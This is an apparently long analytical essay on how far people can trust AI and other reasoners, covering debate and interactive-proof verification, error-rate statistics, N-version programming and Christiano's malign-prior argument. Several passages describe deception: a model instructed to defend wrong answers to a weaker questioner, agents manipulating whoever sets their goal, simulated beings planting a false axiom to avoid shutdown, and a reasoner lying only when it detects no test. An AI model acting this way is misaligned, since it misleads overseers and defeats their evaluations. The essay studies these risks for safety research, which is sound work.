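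Debate avoids this problem by using two provers who argue for opposite answers. Suppose a calculation takes a million steps, some of which are human judgements, and the provers disagree about the result. The verifier asks both for the state of the calculation after 500,000 steps. If they agree on it, their dispute is about the second half. Otherwise, it is about the first. After 20 halvings, they disagree about a single step. The verifier checks that step, or asks a person to judge it, and finds out which prover was wrong.

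Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. They proved that debate between ideal debaters can decide any problem in PSPACE, and Chen and colleagues note that this result still holds when the computation consults human judgement. But debate relies on at least one debater being truthful and able to find the other's mistake. If both defend the same falsehood, the verifier has no dispute to settle. Irving and his co-authors acknowledged that the method also depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie.

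The 2018 proof also assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) removes that assumption for the honest debater. Its protocols give the honest debater a winning strategy that takes a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, these protocols can verify any feasible computation with a constant number of human judgements, under appropriate assumptions.

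A dishonest debater may still be able to hide its error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debater who splits a problem into many smaller ones and answers just one wrongly, so that neither side can feasibly find out which. The opponent may be sure the argument contains an error but unable to point to it.

In the newer protocol, the opponent gives probabilities instead of finding the error. Suppose exactly one of 100 smaller claims is false and nobody can tell which. The opponent can call each claim 99% likely. The first debater can't improve on these estimates, so it gains nothing by hiding the error. The full protocol repeats this over several rounds and rewards the debaters in each round. This argument assumes that the first debater can't find its own flaw. If it planted the flaw on purpose and remembers where, the opponent's estimates would have to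 account for that.

Chen and colleagues try to do without the second prover. This can't work for every computation, because if a single wrong human judgement could change the result, the verifier has to check every judgement, even if there are a million. They therefore consider computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements change, as a majority vote usually does. If the result can tolerate changes to a fraction ε of the judgements, the most efficient protocol needs a number of human judgements proportional to 1/ε (100 when ε is 1%), however many the whole computation uses. The protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

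One argument for treating robustness as a natural requirement is that people make mistakes, and a result that depends on every single judgement wouldn't mean much. This seems right for reviews and surveys, but it doesn't apply to a long chain of reasoning, in which one bad step can make the conclusion false.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

In these debate results, human judgements define the correct answer, so the human can't be wrong. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead makes the human the verifier and allows her to make mistakes.

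In the main example, an organiser has to decide whether to accept a conference schedule written by a language model. She lists every requirement, for instance that no speaker has two sessions at once. In each round she draws a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if any check fails.

Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule violates one. Each check has a 95% chance of missing the violation, so the probability that 59 checks all miss it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The model can't improve its chances of passing by arguing well, since it doesn't control which requirements are drawn or what the records contain.

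The organiser can keep a score that starts at 1. If she makes no mistakes, each passed check multiplies the score by 1/0.95, and she accepts the schedule when the score reaches 20. If the schedule has a conflict, the score does not increase on average, because a failed check sets it to zero. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1/20, even if the model adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far.

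If she carries out each check correctly with probability at least 90%, a pass is weaker evidence, and the same method gives 66 checks instead of 59. Her mistakes may also make her reject a schedule with no conflicts. Even if the model always answers properly, the guaranteed probability that she accepts such a schedule is only 0.9⁶⁶, or about one in a thousand. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 100 requirements would take 332 passed checks. If she draws at random only a fifth of the time and spends the other rounds following up suspicious answers, the number rises to 1,663.

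In this example she would do better to check each of the twenty requirements on the list, which would be certain to find the conflict if she made no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues say the same about their list of 100. Sum-check needs so few questions because an error in one value affects almost every possible challenge, whereas an error in a schedule stays in one place.

Questioning looks better in their other example, where a person has to check the product of two 20 × 20 matrices. The targets are to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time. They assume that a person who multiplies the matrices directly gets it right about 93.8% of the time, so she might accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. With the same total effort, five rounds of Freivalds' test lower that upper limit to 3.3% and still accept a correct product at least 91.1% of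 the time. But these figures depend on assumptions about how hard each task is for a person. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, it also meets both targets.

Nobody has measured how reliably people carry out such checks. The guarantee has to hold for every answer the model might give, including a truthful one that it presents confusingly, so a good average success rate would not be enough. Zhang and colleagues exclude tasks without a definite right answer, such as contested judgements and creative work.

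### When another model asks the questions

People might prefer to leave the questioning to a second model. In Sedoc, Zhang and Foster's *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. A second model then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. The paper tests whether answers that the second model accepts and the first never changes are more accurate than the rest.

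The table combines results from this study and from Zhang and colleagues. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. The researchers used 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge.

| Test | Answering model | Questioning model | Accuracy when accepted unchanged | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% |
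| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% |

On GPQA Diamond, acceptance was a useful sign of a correct answer for the first two pairs, but the Gemini pair's difference could be due to chance. On Humanity's Last Exam, the accuracy gap between accepted and other answers collapsed for the two weaker pairs, and for Sonnet and Haiku the accepted answers were 7 points less accurate than the others. Zhang and colleagues calculate that chance could just barely explain this too. They could not recompute the result for Opus and Sonnet because the records do not show when answers changed.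 The strongest pair kept a gap of about 28 points overall, but on the 25 engineering questions its accepted answers were 24 points less accurate than the rest.

Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. They can't be right that the collapse of the gap is a warning sign that requires no knowledge of the right answers, because the gap is a difference in accuracy and nobody can calculate it without them. A user with a new question sees only that the second model accepted the answer.

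It is also unclear how much the questioning adds. On GPQA Diamond, Sedoc and colleagues simply asked Sonnet each question eight times. The eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. When Haiku had to make at least one challenge before accepting, it accepted 65% of the answers unchanged, and 89.9% of them were right. But the two methods catch somewhat different errors, since answers that passed both were right 96.3% of the time.

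Zhang and colleagues also tested deliberate deception by giving Sonnet the right answer and telling it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers, and 18 when Sonnet was also told that it was facing a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence. Haiku rejected more than 90% of the wrong answers in both cases, which is encouraging, but the experiment tried only two ways of lying, and soundness would require a limit on the error for every possible way.

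Training the verifier doesn't supply that limit either. Hammond and Adam-Day train verifiers on examples with known answers and distinguish a low average error from a low worst-case error. But a prover may still find cases where the verifier does worse than on any training example. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), the verifier estimates the probability that a solution is correct, and that estimate can be wrong.

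*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) describes a verifier that learns to accept a patch of water as evidence that a picture contains a ship. An honest prover can nearly always convince it, because most ships are on water, but a dishonest prover can also convince it with a picture of an empty sea. An auditor could look for such weaknesses by trying to fool the verifier on a set of test pictures. If every attempt failed, she would have evidence that the verifier is reliable on those pictures, but no proof that it is sound.

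## What does a record without errors show?

Few people who trust a pocket calculator have read its code or questioned it. They trust it because it has always been right. Anyone with answer access can collect such a record, even the owner of a sealed box, and simple mathematics shows how much trust it justifies.

### How many correct answers are enough?

Suppose a reasoner is wrong on a fraction e of some set of questions, and we pick n of them at random. The probability that it gets them all right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 300 questions, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. With a higher error rate, it is smaller. So if the reasoner makes no mistakes in 300 answers, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%.

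"95% confident" means that a reasoner with an error rate of 1% or more would fail this test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that the reasoner being tested has a 95% probability of an error rate below 1%, because that probability also depends on how likely such a low rate was before the test.

To rule out an error rate of e with the same confidence, we need about 3/e correct answers and no wrong ones. Ruling out an error rate of one in a million takes about three million correct answers, and ruling out one in a billion takes about three billion. Checking three billion answers at one per second, without a break, would take about 95 years.

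Engineers face this problem with aircraft control software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this standard fails about once in ten billion hours, so testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. Such a strict standard is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

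Testers usually fix each fault they find, but successive fixes help less and less. In one military system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so those that remain cause failures only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the earlier record may not apply to the repaired program.

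### From a clean record to belief in soundness

Suppose we initially think a reasoner is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A sound reasoner is certain to answer 300 questions correctly, while an unsound one that errs 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of doing so. After 300 correct answers, the probability that the reasoner is sound therefore rises from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.049), or about 95%, by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. This result depends heavily on how often an unsound reasoner would err.

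| Error rate if unsound | Probability of soundness after 300 correct answers | After a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50.8% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 50.01% | 73% |

We don't know which row applies. Suppose we assign a probability of 50% to soundness, 25% to an error rate of 1%, and 25% to an error rate of one in a million. After 300 correct answers, these probabilities become about 66%, 2% and 33%. The 1% error rate is now unlikely, but soundness is still only about twice as likely as the one-in-a-million rate, as it was at the start.

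A clean record is much better evidence that the next answer will be correct than that the reasoner is sound. Suppose we start by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n correct answers, the probability that the next one is correct is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 99.7% when n is 300. The probability that the next 300 are *all* correct is only about 50%. No number of correct answers could make soundness probable, because our starting assumption gives an error rate of exactly zero no probability.

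Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result for software that runs continuously. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees the software run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours. To give even odds that it will run for a million hours after testing it for only a thousand, she essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. They also apply the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula to methods of writing software. If all ten products of a method have met the required standard, the eleventh still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short.

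Whether rare errors matter depends on what people do with the answers. One wrong multiplication in a million would hardly bother a shopkeeper. But the programmers of Alexander's simulated civilisation would use the entries in L as axioms, and a single false axiom can lead to any number of false theorems.

### Questions we can check and questions we can't

These calculations apply only to the set of questions we sampled from. This is fine when checking is possible but takes a lot of work. If a reasoner has answered 10,000 questions and we check a random 300, a clean result is some evidence about the other 9,700. But people often want to trust a reasoner on questions that nobody can check, and the sample can't include any of those.

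Suppose a reasoner says whether programs stop, and we check its answers by running each program for up to a billion steps. The reasoner's secret method is to run the program for a trillion steps and answer "never stops" if it is still running. Whenever our check settles the question, the reasoner is right, so its record stays perfect no matter how many programs we try. But it is wrong about every program that stops after more than a trillion steps.

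Littlewood and Strigini found the same difficulty with ordinary software. An operating system may be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from test results in another. The random checks in sum-check and Freivalds' test avoid this problem because any error in the claim provably affects many of the possible challenges. We have no such proof that a reasoner's errors on unsolved problems would also appear on solved ones, and the problem is worse if the reasoner can recognise a test.

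### Conjectures that held for a long time

Mathematicians have a similar problem when they test a conjecture about all whole numbers, because they can only try numbers small enough to compute with. In 1919 George Pólya counted the prime factors of each number, including repeats, so 10 = 2 × 5 has an even number of them and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has an odd number. According to Baker's *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, Pólya checked every limit from 2 to 1,500 and found that at least half of the numbers up to that limit have an odd number of prime factors. He then conjectured that this always holds.

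According to MathWorld's *Pólya Conjecture*, C. B. Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958, and R. S. Lehman found the first explicit counterexample in 1960. In *A Numerical Investigation on Cumulative Sum of the Liouville Function*, Tanaka (1980) checked every number up to a billion and found that the smallest counterexample is 906,150,257. Anyone who tried the numbers in order would have seen more than 900 million successes before the first failure.

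Tanaka's figures show roughly 300,000 counterexamples below a billion, all close together. By the 3/e rule, a random sample of 10,000 numbers below a billion would very probably have included one. But nobody in 1919 had a reason to choose a billion as the limit, and no method of picking a whole number at random gives every whole number an equal chance.

Some patterns fail even later. A standard estimate of the number of primes below x has been too high for every large x that anyone has tested. Yet mathematicians have proved that it is too low for some larger x, and Baker reports that the first such x is at most slightly above 10³¹⁶.

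Examples like these might suggest that successful tests of individual numbers, taken alone, give no support to a claim about every number. Baker (2007) argued for this view in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?* He reasoned that there are infinitely many numbers, that a number's size affects its properties, and that every number we can test is small.

Baker still thinks that small numbers are unrepresentative, but he now argues that this makes them a harder test. If we were testing a claim about the limits of human strength, a thousand professional athletes would be a biased sample, but a better one than a thousand people picked at random, because an athlete is more likely to exceed the claimed limit. Similarly, the numbers up to 1,000 include many squares, primes and other special cases, and conjectures tend to fail at such cases. For example, 2 is the only even prime, and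 Goldbach's conjecture has to exclude it.

This seems right for conjectures that would fail because of something unusual about one number. It applies less well to Pólya's conjecture, which is about a running total. The conjecture fails at 906,150,257, but not because of any special property of that number, so no collection of small special cases would have suggested that it was false.

Our other knowledge about a conjecture therefore matters as much as the number of cases checked. *Non-deductive justification in mathematics* (Paseau, 2023) explains why mathematicians are nearly certain of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked it up to about 4 × 10¹⁸, and in 2013 Harald Helfgott proved a slightly weaker claim, that every odd number from 7 onwards is the sum of three primes. Larger even numbers also tend to be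 the sum of two primes in more ways. Even numbers around 100,000 can be written this way in at least 500 ways, so a sudden drop to zero much later would be very surprising. The early cases were therefore the most likely to fail. Early cases are a weak test of the conjecture that no odd number is perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors), because mathematicians have proved that any exception must be greater than 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

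Paseau also gives a general argument against sceptics. Its only assumptions are that each new success adds some support and that support can't exceed a fixed maximum. As we test 0, 1, 2 and so on, the support must therefore level off, so nearly all the support that testing in this order could give comes from some finite set of early cases. This is correct, but it doesn't show where that set ends or whether the total support is large. We might need to test far more numbers than any computer could reach, and still end up with very little support.

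A reasoner's record usually resembles the evidence about odd perfect numbers more than the evidence for Goldbach's conjecture, because the questions we can check tend to be the easier ones. Success on them is therefore only weak evidence that the reasoner gets the rest right. A few hundred correct answers to the hardest questions we can check would probably justify more trust than a million correct multiplications.

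### A century of set theory without a contradiction

The reasoner could also be an axiom system, whose record is the theorems people have proved from it. In 1893 Gottlob Frege published the first volume of a system meant to derive arithmetic from logic. One of its axioms in effect allowed every property to define a set. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about the property of not being a member of oneself. If R is the set of all sets with this property, then R is a member of itself exactly when it is not. Frege's system was therefore inconsistent, although nobody had reported a contradiction in the nine years since that first volume.

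Those nine years were weak evidence because few people had worked closely with the system. The contradiction takes only a few lines to derive, but somebody had to look in the right place. Frege himself gave little weight to records in arithmetic. Baker quotes his 1884 remark that numbers lack the uniformity that makes induction reliable elsewhere.

Modern set theory (ZFC) has a much better record. Ernst Zermelo published the first version of its axioms in 1908, and generations of mathematicians have used them since, some of them looking for contradictions. They would almost certainly have found one as short as Russell's by now. We also know why Russell's argument fails in ZFC. A property there can only pick out members of a set that already exists. Given a set A, we can form the set of all members of A that are not members of themselves. Russell's reasoning then proves only that this new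 set is not a member of A, which is not a contradiction.

Paseau suggests that evidence short of proof may be the only way to justify believing that mathematics as a whole is consistent. Gödel's second theorem makes this plausible, since any proof that ZFC is consistent needs an assumption that ZFC can't prove. The record deserves considerable weight, but the 3/e rule can't turn it into a number, because the theorems people prove are not a random sample. Most ordinary mathematics uses only a small part of ZFC's strength, so the record mainly tests that part. Even the shortest proof of a contradiction might also be too long for anyone to find.

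A record without contradictions also doesn't show that the axioms are true. The earlier example, PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", would produce such a record too. Mathematicians also judge axioms by their consequences, which is a different kind of evidence.

### When several reasoners agree

If one reasoner might be wrong, we could ask several and trust the majority. If three reasoners each err once in a million questions, and their errors are independent, at least two will err on the same question about three times in a trillion. Engineers hoped for a similar benefit from *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and a vote decides the output.

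In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 such programs, each of which had to read simulated radar signals and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Once a program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases and compared its results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

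Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed in 0.07% of the cases. Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 126 expected if failures had been independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, including programs from different universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these possibilities.

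Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs can fail together even if their programmers have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of questions are hard, and each of two reasoners independently gets half of the hard ones wrong and all the others right. Each is wrong on 0.5% of questions. If their errors were independent across all questions, both would be wrong on 0.0025% of them. Instead, both are wrong on 0.25%, a hundred times as many. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, the two reasoners also agree whenever both are wrong.

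Supporters of N-version programming objected that the result would have been different if the programs had been written in a more disciplined way. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson cite a NASA study of 20 programs, written by a method close to the one their critics favoured, which also found that failures were not independent. Voting among three of Knight and Leveson's own programs still cut the average failure rate from about 700 in a million to about 40, but independent failures would have cut it to about one in a million.

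When errors are very rare, testing can't establish that they are independent either. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

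The idea has recently come back. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. But repeated answers from the same model are hardly independent. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each science question eight times in the test described earlier, 8.5% of its unanimous answers were wrong. Different models may share fewer errors, but they may still fail on the same hard questions.

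### When the answer key is wrong

All these records depend on somebody knowing the right answers. Knight and Leveson accepted that their 28th program might share a fault with all the others, because another shared fault would only have strengthened their conclusion. But such a fault would hide an error from someone who wants to know whether a reasoner is sound.

Even answer keys written by experts can contain many errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers had checked the collection, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced an update on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.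 Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338. A review like this can still miss errors, especially if the AI system and the human reviewers make the same mistake as the problem's author.

A problem can contain an error and still have the right official answer, but when the official answer is wrong, a reasoner that answers correctly loses a mark. If the answer key is wrong on 1% of questions, a sound reasoner that answers every question has about a 5% chance of matching it 300 times in a row. A perfect score would then be a reason for suspicion, since the reasoner may have seen the key or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

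## What if the reasoner wants its readers to believe something?

The inhabitants of Alexander's simulated civilisation find a monolith with a request to type in axioms, so they have some reason to think that somebody will read what they type, and they may want something from that reader. Suppose they realise they live in a simulation and fear that the programmers will switch it off. They could type true axioms for centuries and then add the false axiom that their simulation will eventually print a sentence that settles the continuum hypothesis. Programmers who believed this would keep the machine running, and they could never disprove it by waiting.

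A reasoner that wants its readers to believe something can choose which falsehoods to state and when, whereas an ordinary faulty reasoner makes mistakes wherever its faults happen to lie.

### A goal defined by a simulated person

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposes deliberately relying on a simulated person's conclusions. People who build a powerful AI system have to give it a goal, but nobody can write down exactly what people value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it "indirect normativity" to specify a process that would find the right goal instead of specifying the goal itself. In Christiano's version, the process is one person thinking for a very long time.

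The designers start with a mathematical model of the person's brain, and they have to trust that it behaves as she would in everything that affects her judgement. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) points out that every simplification in the model is an ethical decision. Hungry people may be less charitable, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but the experience of hunger may also be part of why people care about the suffering of others. The designers could avoid such choices by recording the person's behaviour and accepting whatever short programs reproduce the recordings. They would then have to trust those programs, which Christiano argued against four years later.

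Next, the designers describe an environment in which the modelled person can reflect, perhaps for centuries, with the help of powerful computers. They have to trust that this will make her wiser, not just stranger. Someone must also decide how long she reflects, and few people have any intuition about whether two thousand years would be better than two hundred.

At the end, the person outputs a utility function, which scores how good every possible future is. In a variant from an online discussion, she outputs just one number, which the AI tries to make as large as possible. Even a perfect model of her shows only what she would conclude, so the designers have to trust both her intentions and her judgement. A small mistake could matter a great deal, because an AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal as far as it can may produce a future that the right goal would rank very low.

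Nobody needs to run the simulation. The person's output is definite even if nobody can calculate it, just as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ is. The AI acts on its best guess about that output, so the designers also have to trust its guesses. One defence is that people can already reason about what such a person would probably conclude, so an equally capable AI could too. *Indirect decision theory* proposes delegating still more to the AI, including how to choose actions once the goal is fixed.

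Christiano offered the proposal as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not think it was an adequate solution.

### Can the AI influence the person?

One participant in the online discussion objected that the AI might influence the person whose output defines its goal. She exists only in a definition, so the AI can't send her a message. But she may try to predict what the AI will do, and then its behaviour affects her decision.

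Suppose she is choosing between two goals, one that would be good for people and one that is trivially easy to achieve. She uses her computers to simulate the AI pursuing each. The AI realises that she may be simulating it, so it behaves terribly whenever it has the good goal. She sees this and chooses the easy goal, which the AI can satisfy best. The objector thought this counted strongly against indirect normativity in general, whatever kind of object the person outputs.

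Another participant replied that the AI has no control over a program that takes no input from it. The simulated person should receive no input and output her result blindly, and she should avoid simulating the AI for the same reason she should avoid simulating any other dangerous AI. On this view, the AI may affect how well the goal is achieved, but it cannot influence the people who write the goal down. Christiano answered that once she was powerful enough, she would let the AI in, in order to control it. The objector took him to mean that she might begin to reason about the AI once she had enough theory to do so safely.

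Isolation blocks the attack while it lasts. But someone who never considers how the AI will use her output is likely to choose a bad goal, so she will have to consider it eventually. The proposal then depends on her recognising when this is safe, which the designers must also take on trust.

A later post, *An argument against indirect normativity*, reports that Christiano agreed that a related objection was serious. The post withholds the details but says the objection involves "basilisks", scenarios in which merely thinking about a powerful agent exposes a person to its threats. One respondent accepted that a distant attacker could use blackmail to take over an AI not designed to resist it, and added that nobody yet knew how to describe a design that would. Another doubted that blackmail differs from hard bargaining, and suggested that the simulated researchers could refuse to bargain until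 they were good at it, since they could notice any problem that people outside had already noticed. This seems right about known problems, but it does not protect against a threat that works the first time somebody thinks of it.

### Simple programs with inhabitants

The 2012 discussion also raised the possibility that an AI that considers every simple explanation of its observations could conclude that it is living in a simulation run by someone with motives of their own. Christiano developed an argument of this kind in a 2016 blog post about the *universal prior*, an idealised method of prediction also known as the Solomonoff prior.

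The method considers every program that outputs a sequence of 0s and 1s and weights each by its length, with every additional bit halving the weight. To predict the next bit of some data, such as the signal from a camera, we keep the programs that have matched the data so far and compare the total weight of those that output 0 next with the total weight of those that output 1. No computer can carry out the method in full, because that would require determining what every program will eventually print.

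Some short programs simulate whole universes. Christiano expected that a Turing machine with two to four states could probably simulate a universe that has simple laws and can support life.

1. In some of these universes, intelligent life evolves and gradually gains control of most of its surroundings.
2. Some of the inhabitants work out their own physics. They realise that somebody elsewhere may be running their universe as one of the programs in a universal prior, and they guess which physical events the program might record as output.
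3. They care about what happens in other universes, so they look for people who use the universal prior to make important decisions.
4. They arrange the recorded events so that their program's output matches those people's data. Their program makes correct predictions and keeps its weight.
5. When an important decision arrives, they change the output to whatever will lead the users to act as they want.

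Christiano thought such programs were probably the largest part of the universal prior when people use it for important decisions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* makes the same case, arguing that a very simple program can specify a lawful universe whose inhabitants pursue goals.

These programs could outweigh an honest one that simulates our universe and reads off the camera's signal, because the honest program has to specify where in the universe the camera is and how to turn its physical state into bits. The scheming programs don't have to specify this, since their inhabitants look for important cameras themselves.

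The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the laws of either universe take 500 bits to specify and locating our camera takes another 300, so the honest program takes 800 bits. The inhabitants of the other universe use an output channel that takes 100 bits to specify. Only one such civilisation in a thousand makes the attempt, which adds 10 bits, and those that do must divide their efforts among 2¹⁰⁰ possible targets, which adds another 100. Including the 500 bits for the laws, the scheming program takes 710 bits, so it has 2⁹⁰ times as much weight as the honest one. With 2²⁰⁰ targets it takes 810 bits, and the honest program has about a thousand times as much weight as the scheming one.

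A well-known guarantee for this kind of predictor still allows serious errors. If a program of K bits produces the data, the predictor's total loss over all time is at most about K bits. Giving the true outcome a probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits of loss, so a limit of 800 bits allows about 40 such errors. The guarantee doesn't restrict when they happen. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* objected that a program with goals of its own could wait indefinitely before making a false prediction.

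### Can the inhabitants reach the output?

The inhabitants of a simulated universe never see what their program prints. In Alexander's story they have a keyboard to control the output, but here they must guess which events in their universe determine it. The post *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* prompted a detailed defence from Christiano and a long exchange about whether such guesses could succeed.

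His critic considers a Turing machine that simulates the universe on some tapes and prints its output on another. The rules for printing are independent of the rules that govern the universe, so the inhabitants can learn everything about their physics and still know nothing about the output. If there are 80 relevant instructions and each might print 0, print 1 or do nothing, there are 3⁸⁰ possibilities, and intelligence can't help anyone choose between them. The critic adds that sensible inhabitants would not devote much to a project with such poor odds.

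Christiano replies that the camera faces the same difficulty. Nobody designed it to match the printing rules of a Turing machine, and a rule that reads off exactly its signal would need many extra instructions. The inhabitants only have to do better than the camera. They can use many possible channels at once, for instance by running physics experiments at unprecedented energies, arranging clumps of matter the size of stars, or building a quadrillion cameras. They can also ignore every printing rule they cannot control, though they would never find out whether any of this had worked.

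Christiano has the stronger argument here, because the predictor compares programs with each other and even a tiny weight may be enough. But his reply depends on how much simpler the controllable channels are than a camera. He thinks they are far simpler, but he hasn't calculated the difference.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different objection. The inhabitants live in a computable universe, so they can't compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. At best they can study people who use a practical approximation. A practical method would favour programs that run quickly, and a program that simulates galaxies for billions of years before it makes a prediction is extremely slow. The inhabitants therefore have little influence on a practical predictor, even though they can work it out. They can influence the ideal predictor, but they can't fully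 work out its users.

They also face a problem if they simulate a user whose predictor runs their own universe. That simulation contains a slower copy of themselves, which contains a still slower one. By the time their simulation reaches the moment when the user reads their output, that moment may be far in their past.

One reply compares the inhabitants to one of ten experts advising a government. She can guess which signals the government will trust without building a copy of it. This is a fair answer to the claim that influence requires a complete simulation. The objector responds that a small error in an approximation sometimes changes the whole result, as when a model of air flowing over a wing omits the thin layer next to the surface. The point about speed seems stronger to me than either analogy. It suggests that any real predictor with a strict time limit is much less exposed to this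 influence than the ideal one.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* starts from a more basic objection, that if we really were likely to be in a simulation whose creators might interfere, a good predictor should take that into account. The post partly abandons this view because the universal prior treats the predictor as if it stood outside the world. People expect any reasoner they meet to be part of the universe and to run on a brain or a computer. The universal prior doesn't include this assumption, so it assigns a low probability to the position of the predictor's camera and may favour a far-fetched explanation for it.

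The same post quotes the researcher Wei Dai, who imagines a civilisation running a trillion physical reconstructions of our planet, each with hidden machines that can alter crucial events. Each reconstruction would have roughly the same weight as the original, so the predictor should constantly expect the laws of nature to fail. The post answers that important moments eventually become rare, and that the predictor learns from each one that passes without interference. But the predictor could learn slowly, and its expectation of interference might affect decisions for many years.

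*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* also lists the conditions the schemers need. Their universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because pointing to a very late time takes more bits. The inhabitants must care about other universes, have enormous computing power to spare, and perhaps coordinate with rival civilisations attempting the same thing. The post concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the universal prior is probably not malign "in practice". That is a reasonable conclusion, since the dispute depends on the lengths of programs that nobody has written. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* holds that a more general argument, which does not need the universal prior, shows how somebody could manipulate an oracle, a system built to answer questions.

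### Recognising a test

The schemers in Christiano's argument predict correctly until a decision matters. A reasoner that recognised when it was being tested could similarly answer the test questions correctly and give false answers elsewhere. The 3/e rule would not apply to it, because the rule assumes that a reasoner errs as often on the questions people check as on the rest.

Suppose the reasoner gives a false answer to 1% of questions when it sees no sign of a test, and never does so when it recognises one. If it recognises no tests, its chance of answering 300 test questions without a false answer is 4.9%, as before. If it recognises 80% of them, the chance rises to about 55%, and at 99% it is about 97%. The record looks the same in each case, so a reader can't interpret it without a rough idea of how often the reasoner recognises tests.

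Researchers can measure this ability in a language model by showing it a mix of tests and ordinary conversations and asking which are which. They have to count ordinary conversations mistaken for tests as well as missed tests, because a model that calls everything a test will identify every test correctly. They can also count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it seems to be in a test, but this leaves out every case in which it notices and doesn't mention it.

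Neither measurement shows whether the model is honest. An honest model may notice a test and answer exactly as it would have anyway. A low score is not entirely reassuring, since a model with something to hide could pretend not to notice. Comparing answers to the same questions with and without signs of a test is more informative. A difference would show that the record is a poor guide to ordinary use. If there is no difference, the model may be honest, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

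### What a motive does to the evidence

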